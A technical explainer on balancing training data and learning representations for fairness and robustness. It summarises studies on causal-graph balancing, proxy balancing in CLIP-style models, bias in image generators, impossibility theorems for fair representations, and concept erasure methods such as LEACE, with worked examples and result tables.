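*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) tests how well joint balancing works under different causal graphs. Joint balancing makes the label independent of the attribute, either with weights like Makar and D'Amour's or by discarding some cases. Schrouff and colleagues mostly used artificial attributes so that they could also build test data in which the attribute and label were unrelated.

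In the anti-causal task, a network learned to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The top of each image was replaced with coloured noise, which was red for 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones. In the causal-direction task, a language model predicted whether readers had found an Amazon review helpful, using reviews with meaningless suffixes. Two further versions made the digit task harder. One added a green cross whose position was also associated with the label, and only the colour was balanced. In the other, called entangled, the colour depended on both the label and the attribute.

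| Task | Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy with no association | Worst group | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Unbalanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% | 53.9 |
| Digits | Jointly balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 1.8 |
| Reviews | Only the label balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% | 54.2 |
| Reviews | Jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% | 6.0 |
| Digits with a cross | Jointly balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% | 9.4 |
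| Entangled digits | Jointly balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 55.4 |

Balancing solved the simple digit task. The network was almost equally accurate on both kinds of test data, and Schrouff and colleagues could not recover the colour from its internal features.

On reviews, balancing made the model much fairer, but they conclude that it sacrificed a lot of accuracy, which fell from 65.8% to 57.4%. Those two figures come from different test data. When both models were tested on the same data, with no association, the balanced model was slightly more accurate. A later experiment gives stronger evidence that balancing reduces accuracy. In it, models with a marginal penalty were more accurate across the test populations when trained on the original data than on the balanced data.

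The network learned to rely on the green cross, and its accuracy fell by 12 points when the cross stopped predicting the label. Balancing one factor had not removed the other factor's association with the label.

The entangled case fails for a different reason. Suppose a light appears in every image that shows a pilot or a man, and that sex and the label are independent, with all four combinations equally common. Three of the four combinations have the light, and two of those three are pilots, so the best predictor scores images with the light at 67% and images without it at zero. Men average 67% because they all have the light, while women average 33% because only half of them do. The predictor therefore depends on sex even though the data are perfectly balanced. The light belongs to the shared part of the input described earlier.

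Schrouff and colleagues derive two conditions that together guarantee success, if the model learns the best predictor for the balanced data:

- Once A is known, the unlinked and shared parts of the input carry no information about the label or about W.
- W is independent of A among cases with the same label.

The simple digit task meets both conditions. The cross and the entangled colour violate the condition on the rest of the input. The reviews violate the condition on W because their label is a collider. Even when both conditions hold, a model may fail to separate W from everything else, so the quality of its internal features also matters.

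Schrouff and colleagues also tried to diagnose a failure on real data, a set of celebrity photographs in which about half of the women and 7% of the men had blond hair. Balancing the data raised a blond-hair classifier's worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below its overall accuracy of 83.9%. Starting from a network already trained on other images helped only a little. A conditional penalty almost eliminated the equalized odds gap, but worst-group accuracy fell to 14.6%. These results resembled those of the green-cross experiment, so they suspect that another factor is associated with the label, though they did not identify it. Hair length is a plausible candidate, since Jung and colleagues found that their blond-hair classifier relied on it.

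### Why balancing does not delete an arrow

Joint balancing makes Y and A independent, so it is tempting to think of the balanced data as coming from the same graph with the unwanted link removed. Schrouff and colleagues prove that this is wrong in general. Balancing changes how often each combination of Y and A occurs, but leaves the distribution of inputs within each combination as it was:

Q(X, Y, A) = P(X | Y, A) × P(Y) × P(A),

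where P is the original distribution and Q the balanced one. An independence that compares cases with the same label, such as W ⊥ A | Y, survives this change. An independence across all cases, such as W ⊥ A, may not.

The earlier example of shoe reviews shows the difference. Half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones discuss fit, but readers find 70% of the positive reviews helpful and only 30% of the negative ones. The developer balances the data so that half of each group is helpful.

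| | Discuss fit, original data | Discuss fit, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 50% | 40% |
| Negative reviews | 50% | 60% |

Helpful negative reviews are rare in the original data, and 83% of them discuss fit. Giving them more weight raises the share of negative reviews that discuss fit, while the share of positive reviews that do so falls. If the developer could have deleted the link between sentiment and votes, both shares would have stayed at 50%.

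Some of the link between sentiment and helpfulness also remains. In the balanced data, readers find 79% of the positive reviews about fit helpful and 70% of the negative ones, compared with 90% and 50% in the original data. A model that recognises sentiment will still use it, though much less than with the original data.

Balancing can therefore interfere with a penalty. Under the original graph, a predictor should satisfy f(X) ⊥ A, and one that labels reviews helpful if they discuss fit does so. On the balanced data, the same predictor has a parity gap of 19 points, and a marginal penalty would push it to ignore fit. In Schrouff and colleagues' experiments on the Amazon reviews, a moderate penalty made accuracy less stable across test populations if they had balanced the data first, but the same kind of penalty made it more stable on the original data.

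In anti-causal tasks, the right penalty is usually the conditional one, and W ⊥ A | Y still holds after balancing, so the penalty and balancing are compatible in theory. A conditional penalty made little difference on the simple digit task, where balancing had already worked. On the entangled digits, it greatly improved worst-group accuracy. With the green cross, it reduced worst-group accuracy to the level of guessing. Schrouff and colleagues think the penalised model relied only on the cross.

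If combining the two makes both Y ⊥ A and f(X) ⊥ A | Y hold in the balanced data, the predictions also satisfy demographic parity and calibration across groups in that data. The usual conflict between these measures disappears because the base rates are equal across groups. It returns when the model is applied to a population where the base rates differ.

### A separate constraint for each attribute

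The green cross needed its own constraint, and the right one depends on why the cross's position is associated with the label. Kaur and colleagues built a training method on this idea. For each recorded attribute, the analyst states whether it is unrelated to the label, influenced by it, or associated with it through confounding or selection. The program looks up the matching constraint and adds a penalty for it, with a separate weight for each attribute.

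Practitioners need to know only the type of relation, not the complete causal graph. For example, if pilots appear near machines because photographers pose them in cockpits, the label influences the machines, so predictions should be independent of machines among images with the same label.

The experiment tested the method on handwritten digits that varied in colour and rotation. Colour depended on the label, and the strength of this association changed between the training and test data. Rotation was unrelated to the label, but the test images had angles absent from the training data. The table compares the method with others, including two that make a model's features independent of the data source, either overall or among cases with the same label. Invariant risk minimisation is designed to find features whose relation to the label is the same in every source.

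| Method | Colour changes | Rotation changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| Independence from source | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| Independence from source, given the label | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| A constraint for each attribute | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

When both attributes changed, the method reached 54.1%, compared with 39.6% for the best rival in this table. In Kaur and colleagues' full comparison of 15 rivals, the best reached 49.3%, so the advantage was closer to five points. Random guessing would get 50%, and many methods did worse because they had learned to rely on a colour that now pointed to the wrong answer.

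The comparison partly reflects the method's better information, because it received the colour of each training image and how that colour related to the label, while most rivals received only the image's source. Another experiment, on photographs of toys, isolates the effect of the choice of constraint. The lighting depended on the type of toy, and every version of the method received the lighting information.

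| Constraint on the predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 65.5% |
| Independent of lighting | 72.7% |
| Independent of lighting within each source | 76.2% |
| Independent of lighting given the label | 79.7% |
| Independent of lighting given the label, within each source | 85.4% |

The constraint in the last row is the correct one because the sources contained different sets of toys. The incorrect constraints still beat ordinary training, which uses no constraint, but their accuracy dropped below 40% as the penalty grew stronger.

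When the angle of the photograph also varied independently of the label, the method reached 69.6%, compared with 64.0% for ordinary training. Swapping the constraints for lighting and angle removed most of this gain, reducing the result to 65.1%. In all of these experiments, the researchers tuned each method on validation data that resembled the test data, which a developer preparing for an unknown population would not have. The method also cannot remove the influence of an attribute that nobody recorded.

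## Balancing proxies in image and text models

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues raised the example of pilots and cockpits while studying how to prepare training data for real models. They trained over 150 image and text models to test whether developers who balance occupations against gender should balance proxies against it too. Also balancing the proxies reduced one kind of bias but worsened another.

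### Contrastive training and two kinds of bias

The models follow CLIP, a design from 2021. One neural network turns an image into a list of numbers v, and a second turns a caption into a list t of the same length. The product v · t is the score for how well the two match. During training, the model has to pick out the right caption for each image from a batch of captions t₁ to tₙ. It gives caption k the probability

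exp(v · t_k / T) / Σ_j exp(v · t_j / T),

where T is a learned number that controls how sharply the probabilities differ. This is called contrastive training because the captions compete with each other.

Users of a trained image and text model can classify images by writing captions such as "man" and "woman" and checking which one fits better. Developers cannot easily constrain the model's predictions because they don't know which labels people will try. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore balanced the training data and measured two biases.

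Representation bias is an overall preference for one group. If π_k is the share that the developer wants for group k and f_k(X) is the probability that the model gives to that group, then

representation bias = max over k of |π_k − E[f_k(X)]|.

If the target is 50% for each gender, a model that gives "man" an average probability of 80% on photographs of cars and dogs has a representation bias of 0.3.

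Association bias is a gap between groups in how strongly the model predicts some label, here an occupation r:

association bias = max over k and r of |E[f_r(X) | A_k = 1] − E[f_r(X) | A_k = 0]|,

where A_k is 1 for members of group k. This is the largest violation of demographic parity across all groups and occupations. Equalized odds is the usual constraint for an anti-causal task like this one, but it implies demographic parity if balancing has made the label independent of gender.

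### The causal argument for including proxies

A predictor of "pilot" that uses dials can depend on gender even after a developer balances pilots between men and women, because other machines also have dials and appear more often with men. An appendix to the paper states this argument using Veitch and colleagues' three-part division of the input. It assumes the input has no shared part, so the dials belong to the unaffected part W, which the label Y and the proxy P influence but perceived gender A does not. The open path is A ↔ P → W → f(X), where the double arrow stands for confounding or selection. Balancing P against A removes the double arrow.

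If Y and P have no remaining association and the developer balances every proxy, as already assumed, the conclusion follows for the balanced data, but not for new images in which men still appear more often with machines. However, a predictor that uses only W is already counterfactually invariant, even if W correlates with A. For example, the dials in the cockpit would still be there if the pilot had been a woman. Veitch and colleagues left common causes of A and W out of their graphs, and this argument addresses that case. It gives developers a reason to balance proxies if they want demographic parity, but not if they only want gender to have no influence on the prediction.

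The graph also does not quite match the original worry about cockpits, because it shows what influences a single image, while the worry concerned links that a model learns across many. Two of the three test sets for association bias consist of photographs of faces, which have little room to show a setting such as a cockpit. Any bias on those two sets probably comes from learned links between faces and occupations.

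### Choosing the proxies and the weights

The researchers prompted a large language model to list things that might link gender with occupation. The list had 42 items, including briefcases, scrubs, helmets and toothbrushes, each with an occupation as its justification, such as judges for "bench" and authors for "book".

The causal argument calls for different variables. It needs proxies associated with gender, and it assumes that they have no association with the label after balancing. Objects that go with particular occupations are especially likely to violate that assumption, and some may also be legitimate evidence of the occupation. If people in a photograph wear scrubs because they work in a hospital, a model should be able to use the scrubs to recognise their occupation.

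The images had no labels for gender, occupation or proxies, so the researchers inferred them with an image classifier and a keyword search of the captions. Both methods make mistakes. In the paper's example, a classifier could mistake a female astronaut in a photograph for a housewife in an orange jumpsuit. Many captions don't mention gender.

The researchers kept the image-based and caption-based labels separate and balanced each gender label against each occupation label. They illustrate why with eight invented examples. If an attribute counts as present whenever either source detects it, gender and occupation look independent, even though the image-based gender and occupation labels have a correlation above 0.5.

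They argue that balancing the separate labels gives a stronger guarantee than balancing the combined ones. This is not always true, because variables can be independent in pairs but not jointly. Suppose the classifier and the caption each flag "woman" in half the images, independently of each other, and the person is a pilot if and only if exactly one of them does. Neither flag is correlated with "pilot", but two-thirds of the images with at least one flag show pilots, and none of the unflagged images do.

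The balancing algorithm, called M4, gives each image and its caption a weight q. For every group k and label r, the weights should satisfy

|E[q(A_k − π_k)]| ≤ ε_R  and  |E[q(A_k − π_k)Y_r]| ≤ ε_D,

where ε_R and ε_D are small tolerances. The first condition brings the group's weighted share close to its target. Once that holds, the second brings the covariance between group and label close to zero, and two yes-or-no variables with zero covariance are independent. Proxies simply join the list of labels.

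M4 looks for the weights that minimise

½ E[u(q − η)²] + V × (sum of all violations),

while keeping the average weight at η. The first term keeps the weights even, especially for examples with a high usefulness score u, and V is the price of a violation. The program goes through the examples one at a time and keeps a running penalty for each condition. If the examples so far violate a condition, its penalty rises, and later examples that would add to the violation get lower weights. The researchers then used the weights to decide which examples to keep, and kept 90% of the data.

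### The split result

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared models trained on the original data, on data balanced for gender and occupation, and on data also balanced for the proxies. They trained each model on one billion image-text pairs from WebLI, Google's collection of captioned web images. Each model had two networks of about 30 or 100 million parameters each, which is small by today's standards.

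They measured representation bias by comparing the average probabilities of "man" and "woman" on 8,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection that shows mostly objects and animals. For association bias, they used three sets of photographs of people and averaged the gap between men and women over all occupations.

Balancing reduced both biases. Adding the proxies reduced representation bias further, particularly in models that used longer vectors and were trained on more data. But it left association bias worse than balancing without proxies did.

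The causal argument implied that association bias would improve, because it concerns predictions of a label such as "pilot". It does not cover whether a model matches a picture of a car more strongly to "man" than to "woman". The improvement in representation bias may have a simpler explanation. Cars, tools and computers were on the list of proxies, so the researchers had balanced gender directly against the kinds of objects that appear in ImageNet.

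As for association bias, they suggest that the extra constraints competed with the original ones because the algorithm could not satisfy them all. A small example shows how this could happen.

| | Pilots | People with tools | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Women | 5 | 5 | 40 |

A developer who can discard 10 of these 100 images can balance the pilots exactly by dropping five male pilots and five women from the last column. To balance tools as well, she would have to drop five men with tools and five more women, for a total of 20 images. If she can still discard only 10, M4 removes about half of each gap, so adding the proxy constraint leaves more of the association between gender and "pilot" in the data than balancing pilots alone. M4 applies the same penalty V to every violation, so occupations had no priority over toothbrushes.

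The researchers did not test this explanation, and it does not fit well with their keeping 90% of the data, which they describe as the most they could keep while still satisfying the constraints. Their appendix suggests other explanations. Balancing an incomplete list of proxies can increase dependence on gender, and the effects of finite data may outweigh any benefit. Annotation errors could also matter, since M4 balances what the classifier and captions record, which may not match the images.

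### Timing, accuracy and the SigLIP comparison

The researchers tested how quickly models acquire and lose these biases by splitting training into two stages and switching between original and balanced data after 10% or 90% of training. Representation bias depended mainly on the data used last, even if that was only the final tenth. Association bias depended on the total amount of training on balanced data, whether it came first or last. A developer can therefore reduce representation bias with a short final round of training on balanced data, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend using balanced data from the start to reduce association bias.

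Balancing improved image classification on average but made the models worse at matching images with captions. M4 had discarded many images of people, including about 25% of those in which an object detector found an "adult". Few ImageNet images show people, whereas about 40% of the images in COCO, a standard set for caption matching, have captions that mention them. Dropping images of people at random instead produced the same pattern, so the decline in caption matching came from having fewer people in the data.

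A further experiment used SigLIP, a variant of CLIP that classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or not. The researchers first removed pairs in which the caption fitted the image poorly, then trained the model on ten billion examples. To measure association bias, they gave the model images of one man and one woman and tested which one it matched to an occupation such as nurse. The table gives the largest gap for any occupation, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

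| Photographs | No balancing | Balancing with proxies |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, the model chose the favoured gender about 65% of the time instead of 69%. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and caption matching also improved. The whole procedure therefore helped, but the researchers did not train a SigLIP model on data balanced without proxies, so it is unclear whether the proxies contributed or whether the gap would have shrunk more without them.

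### Later work on image and text models

Google used the same balancing techniques in its next release. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that representation bias fell from 35.5% to 7.3% in models of the same size. The older model preferred "man" to "woman" for about 85% of random images, while a bias of 7.3% means preferring one gender for about 57%. The new models also had different training objectives and more languages in their data, so balancing may not explain the whole drop. The main results include no figure for gender and occupation, where the proxies had done harm.

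In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a model's bias can be predicted without considering proxies. They used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of about 200 million people in a public collection of captioned web images. They then took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", and compared the share of women in images captioned with each word to how strongly trained models associated the word with women. A straight-line fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation in a CLIP model's associations, depending on the test photographs, and about 64% in two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

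The unexplained third may partly come from indirect links, in which a word picks up a gender association from other words that often appear with it. These links resemble the route from machines to cockpits to pilots, but Girrbach and colleagues left them for future work. The unexplained third also includes measurement noise and other effects of training, so it does not estimate the influence of proxies. Some of what the direct counts appear to explain may instead be due to proxies that correlate with them.

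Developers may be able to balance proxies without listing them. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) cut the person out of each training photograph and used an image generator to fill the gap with a man in one copy and a woman in another. Everything else then appears equally often with each gender, including details and combinations of objects that nobody labelled. The generator can add stereotypes, such as brighter clothes for women, so the researchers made 30 versions for each gender and kept the one that best preserved the original objects and colours.

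The test used a model that lists the objects in a photograph. "Leakage" is how much more the model's output reveals about gender than the correct list of objects does. The gender ratio shows how unevenly the model predicts "man" and "woman" when the person is masked. A ratio of 1 means it predicts them equally often.

| Training data | Precision in naming objects | Gender ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
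| Original | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Oversampled to balance labelled objects | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Subsampled to balance labelled objects | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Repainted people | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Repainting did better than both forms of resampling on every measure and barely reduced precision. A method that removes gender information from the model's internal features had lower leakage, at 3.3, but its precision fell to 63.3. The experiment used about 28,000 training photographs, and producing 30 versions of every image in a collection of billions would take far more computation than calculating M4's weights.

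Larger models don't solve the problem of several proxies. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models on pictures of city and country cars in which both the background and a nearby object could mislead. Accuracy on the worst combination of car, background and object had almost no correlation with the number of parameters (0.05), compared with 0.48 in a task with a single misleading cue, in which gender is associated with hair colour. The amount of training data was more strongly correlated with accuracy in the two tasks (0.41 and 0.57).

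Models trained on one carefully selected dataset averaged 78.7% on the car task, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size, although the models also differed in design. However, Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025) found in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* that datasets filtered to improve performance tended to produce models with stronger social biases. The two results are compatible because a model can classify unusual images correctly and still associate some groups with stereotypes.

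It is also unclear how much using a less biased CLIP model reduces bias in systems built on it. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) used 29 CLIP models in systems that caption images or answer questions about them. They found no consistent relation between bias in the CLIP model and bias in the full system. They attribute this to the models' internal features becoming alike when developers adapt them to the same language model. Bias also varied with the subject of the images. One model ranked fourth-lowest for gender bias overall but highest on images of guitars, so a low average can hide a strong association with one proxy.

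### Image generators

Image generators have similar problems, and newer ones are not reliably better. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. The models underrepresented women relative to US workforce figures by 20 to 46 percentage points on average. The bias grew from version 1.5 to SDXL, then partly receded in version 3.

Rebalancing the training data requires access to it, which outsiders rarely have. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) gives this as a reason to correct the images during generation instead. But methods that leave the training data alone can also face conflicting goals. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) corrected eight kinds of bias one at a time in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts for 26 occupations. In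 over 29% of cases, reducing one bias made another worse. With some prompts, for example, making athletes more ethnically diverse produced fewer women, because the model drew South Asian athletes mostly as men.

Shukla and colleagues predict such conflicts before correcting anything. To see how balancing gender would affect age, they prompt the model for male and female musicians separately, combine the two sets equally, and check whether the ages have become more or less balanced. These predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the results of the actual corrections. An earlier version of the work, *BiasConnect* (2025), also used conditional independence tests to find which characteristics affect each other. The later version lets users weight each bias and uses those weights to select the next correction, so someone who cares most about gender and occupation can prioritize that goal when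 others conflict with it.

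## Learned representations with no named variables

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues could balance scrubs and briefcases because they had a list of named objects. But a neural network that processes text or images turns each input into a learned representation, typically a list of several hundred numbers, and computes its predictions from that list. Information about a person's sex may be spread thinly across all of the numbers, and none of them has to correspond to anything people could name.

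The individual numbers in a learned representation have no fixed meaning. If a developer rotates the representation space and adjusts the next layer's weights to match, the model makes exactly the same predictions from different numbers. A causal graph can have a node for the whole representation, φ(X), but not for "the proxy" inside it. Training has to separate the unaffected part of the input from the other two parts.

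The usual approach is to apply the earlier independence constraints to the representation instead of the prediction, so that φ(X) ⊥ A or φ(X) ⊥ A | Y. Pogodin and colleagues, for example, designed their penalty for the second. Constraining the representation is a stronger requirement than constraining one predictor, because everything computed from φ(X) inherits the independence.

### One representation for every use

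That inheritance is attractive because, if φ(X) ⊥ A, a data owner could publish the representations and nobody who used only them could violate demographic parity, even on purpose. Richard Zemel and colleagues proposed this in 2013. Many later methods train two networks against each other. One computes the representation, the other predicts A from it, and training adjusts the first to make the second's predictions less accurate.

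Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that this costs accuracy whenever base rates differ. Their argument applies to any yes-or-no predictor that satisfies demographic parity:

1. In each group, the share of people the predictor approves can differ from the share with a positive label by at most the group's error rate, since each mistake changes the count by one person.
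2. Under demographic parity, the predictor approves the same share s of both groups.
3. If the base rates are p₀ and p₁, the two error rates therefore add up to at least |p₀ − s| + |s − p₁|, which is at least |p₀ − p₁|.

In the opening lending example, past approval rates were 60% in group 1 and 30% in group 0. If a predictor satisfies parity, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 30%, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. The overall error rate can be much lower. If group 1 makes up 90% of applicants, a lender could approve 60% of each group, make no mistakes in group 1 and be wrong about 30% of group 0, for an overall error rate of 3%.

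"Error" here means disagreement with the recorded label. If the lender's own prejudice produced the 30-point gap, some of these errors correct the record.

When parity holds only approximately, the minimum falls by the size of the remaining parity gap. Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult income records, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. They trained a network against an adversary optimized to detect sex and varied the adversary's weight.

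| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Men's error plus women's | Difference between the two | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 11.2 | 2.8 |

A weight of 5 removed most of the parity gap and raised overall error by about one point. The theorem hardly matters here because it requires the two error rates to add up to at least 19.7 − 3.2 = 16.5%, and the ordinary network's total was already well above that. It would matter more for a task that a model could otherwise do almost perfectly.

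Zhao and Gordon also prove that matching the groups' representations brings their error rates closer together if the same decision rule suits both groups and the labels contain little noise. In this experiment, the difference in error rates barely changed.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points to equal error rates as an alternative aim, because a perfect predictor satisfies them even when base rates differ. The same is true of equalized odds. A developer might then hope for features that satisfy both φ(X) ⊥ A and φ(X) ⊥ A | Y, so that any model built on them would pass both kinds of test. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show that such features are useless when base rates differ:

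1. Each group's distribution of features is a mixture of the distribution among its positive cases and the distribution among its negative cases, weighted by the base rate.
2. If φ(X) ⊥ A | Y, both groups mix the same two distributions, in different proportions.
3. The mixtures can then be equal only if the two distributions are the same, which means that the features say nothing about the label.

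They also work out how much predictive signal a compromise would lose. For a yes-or-no decision that satisfies equalized odds exactly, the parity gap equals the predictive signal (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) times the difference in base rates. In the hospital archive, the invariant predictor's signal is 90% − 10% = 80 points and the disease rates differ by 60 points, so its parity gap is 48 points. A hospital that wanted a gap of 12 points would have to reduce the signal to 20 points, for instance by ignoring the scans of three in four patients and giving all of those patients the same answer.

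Smola and Smola compared three existing methods for learning fair features with this limit on Adult, COMPAS and Californian census data. Most of the results fell well below it, so the methods lost more signal than the theorem requires. *Fair Representation* (2021) gives a more optimistic account of the same conflict. One representation can satisfy seven group fairness measures exactly when base rates are equal, and can still guarantee all of them approximately when base rates differ.

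### Why the guarantee does not carry over to later tasks

These results concern one population and one label. The original hope was for a representation that developers could reuse, and Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that no useful representation can guarantee fairness for every later use. For demographic parity the proof is short:

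1. Take any classifier that does not give everyone the same answer. There must be someone in one group whom it approves and someone in the other whom it rejects.
2. Imagine a new population in which half the people are like the first person and half are like the second.
3. In that population, the classifier approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

A representation that permits any decision at all permits a classifier like this. Earlier work reported success because the designers evaluated fairness on the same population they had used to build the representation, but a university's applicants, for example, change from year to year and from one programme to the next.

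The proof uses an extreme new population, and a smaller change in population widens the parity gap less. If the share of each group that a classifier approves changes by at most 5 percentage points, the gap grows by at most 10. But real changes can be large. Yang and colleagues found that chest X-ray models with equal error rates across groups in Boston often had unequal ones at other hospitals.

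For equalized odds, two tasks can conflict even in a single population. Suppose the hospital archive also records broken ribs, which 10% of men and 10% of women have, whether or not they have the disease. If the representation allows a perfect diagnosis of the disease, someone asked to predict broken ribs can submit the disease diagnosis instead. Among patients with broken ribs, this flags 80% of the men and 20% of the women. The hospital could prevent this only by removing the information that doctors need to diagnose the disease.

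The general argument starts from the assumption that two labels can be predicted perfectly from a representation and that every classifier built on that representation satisfies equalized odds for both labels.

1. The perfect predictor of each label must then satisfy equalized odds when the other label is the truth.
2. So among people with the first label, the second is equally common in both groups, and likewise among people without it. The same holds with the labels exchanged.
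3. This fixes the ratios between all four combinations of the two labels, so both groups have the same mixture.
4. Each label is then equally common in both groups. If the base rates for either task differ, no such representation exists (unless the two labels are identical or exact opposites).

Lechner and colleagues assume here that the user may be malicious. Someone who only wanted to predict broken ribs as accurately as possible would have no reason to submit the disease diagnosis. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against every possible user, but a representation could still be fair when the user is honest. The theorem also requires perfect accuracy on both tasks, which is rare in practice.

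An auditor also cannot clear a representation by checking one number at a time, since a number that reveals nothing about sex alone may reveal it in combination with another, as pet ownership did with salary. Lechner and colleagues prove that adding the same feature can make the most accurate predictor fairer or less fair, depending on which other features it uses. In the red-car example, adding race made the insurer's predictions fairer by correcting what the insurer inferred from car colour.

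### Probes that find the wrong feature

Developers often receive a finished model and want to remove a concept such as gender from its representations. One popular method trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from φ(X). It deletes the direction the probe uses, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats.

This relies on the probe finding the right direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that the probe may not find it, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. To see why, suppose the representation consists of two numbers, g and m. g is positive for men and negative for women, and m depends only on a person's profession. There are four equally common kinds of people.

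| | g | m | g + m | m after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in profession 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Men in profession 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Women in profession 1 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Women in profession 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

A probe could identify everyone's gender from g alone, and profession is unrelated to gender. But many probes are trained to keep the boundary as far as possible from the nearest people. A boundary based on g alone comes within a distance of 1 of some people, while one based on g + m stays at least 1.41 away from everyone, so such a probe uses g + m.

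Deleting that direction turns m into (m − g)/2, as the last column shows. Before the deletion, a classifier that used only m to predict profession ignored gender and was fair. The deletion makes it unfair, because it now gives men in profession 1 a score of 0 and women in the same profession a score of 2.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in language models. They trained classifiers that did not use a concept, such as the gender of a tweet's writer, and then applied the repeated deletion. A good method should have left these classifiers unchanged. On MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs described earlier, accuracy fell to the level of guessing whenever the concept and the label were associated at all. On two sets of tweets, it fell below 60%.

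Stopping the removal early does not solve the problem. In an artificial task where the concept was sentence length, the researchers could change the length directly. When accuracy began to drop, which is when a developer would normally stop, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 points, more than it had before the removal.

On the tweets, training against an adversary did not noticeably reduce the classifier's reliance on the author's gender or race compared with ordinary training. On MultiNLI, it made a classifier that had ignored negation words start to use them.

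### Erasing a concept without a probe

*LEACE* (2023) describes a method of the same name that uses averages to calculate directly what to remove from a representation. It relies on a theorem that no linear model can predict a concept better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every group has the same average representation. Equal averages prevent better prediction because a linear score's average within a group is the score of the group's average representation. If the groups are men and women, for example, both then have the same average score, and variation around that average can only add to a convex loss.

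Many edits would make the averages equal, and LEACE finds the one that changes the representations least. For an attribute with two values, let d be the difference between the groups' average representations, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. A representation v becomes

v − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(v − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

The fraction estimates how strongly v resembles one group rather than the other, and the formula subtracts that fraction of the difference between the groups. In the example with g and m, the average man and the average woman differ only in g. LEACE replaces g with −m and leaves m unchanged. This removes gender completely and keeps all the information about profession.

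The method did less well on real biographies, where gender and profession are associated. *LEACE* reports a test in which a linear classifier predicted people's professions from BERT representations of their short biographies. The test measured fairness as the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified men and women in each profession, combined over all professions.

| | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
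|---|---|---|
| Original representations | 79.3% | 19.8 points |
| After erasing gender | 77.3% | 8.4 points |
| After erasing gender and refitting the classifier | 78.1% | 15.8 points |

Refitting the classifier undid about two-thirds of the improvement, although the erased representations had not changed. LEACE gives men and women the same average representation across all professions, which is a linear version of demographic parity, whereas the gap compares men and women in the same profession, as equalized odds does.

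He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the linear versions of these two conditions also conflict. Suppose a linear score in the hospital archive averages 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, in both sexes. Since 80% of the men and 20% of the women are sick, men average 0.8 and women 0.2. To make these averages equal without changing anything else, an eraser has to subtract 0.6 from every man's score.

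| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Men, before | 1 | 0 |
| Women, before | 1 | 0 |
| Men, after | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Women, after | 1 | 0 |

Sick men now score only slightly above healthy women, so the score has become worse at detecting the disease. It also now differs by sex even among people with the same diagnosis. The average scores of these men and women were equal before the erasure and now differ by 0.6.

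He et al. tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which indicates that the patient has already been treated. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. They compared LEACE with their own variant, which removes, separately for each diagnosis, the average difference between patients with and without a tube. The results are AUCs.

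| | Original | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
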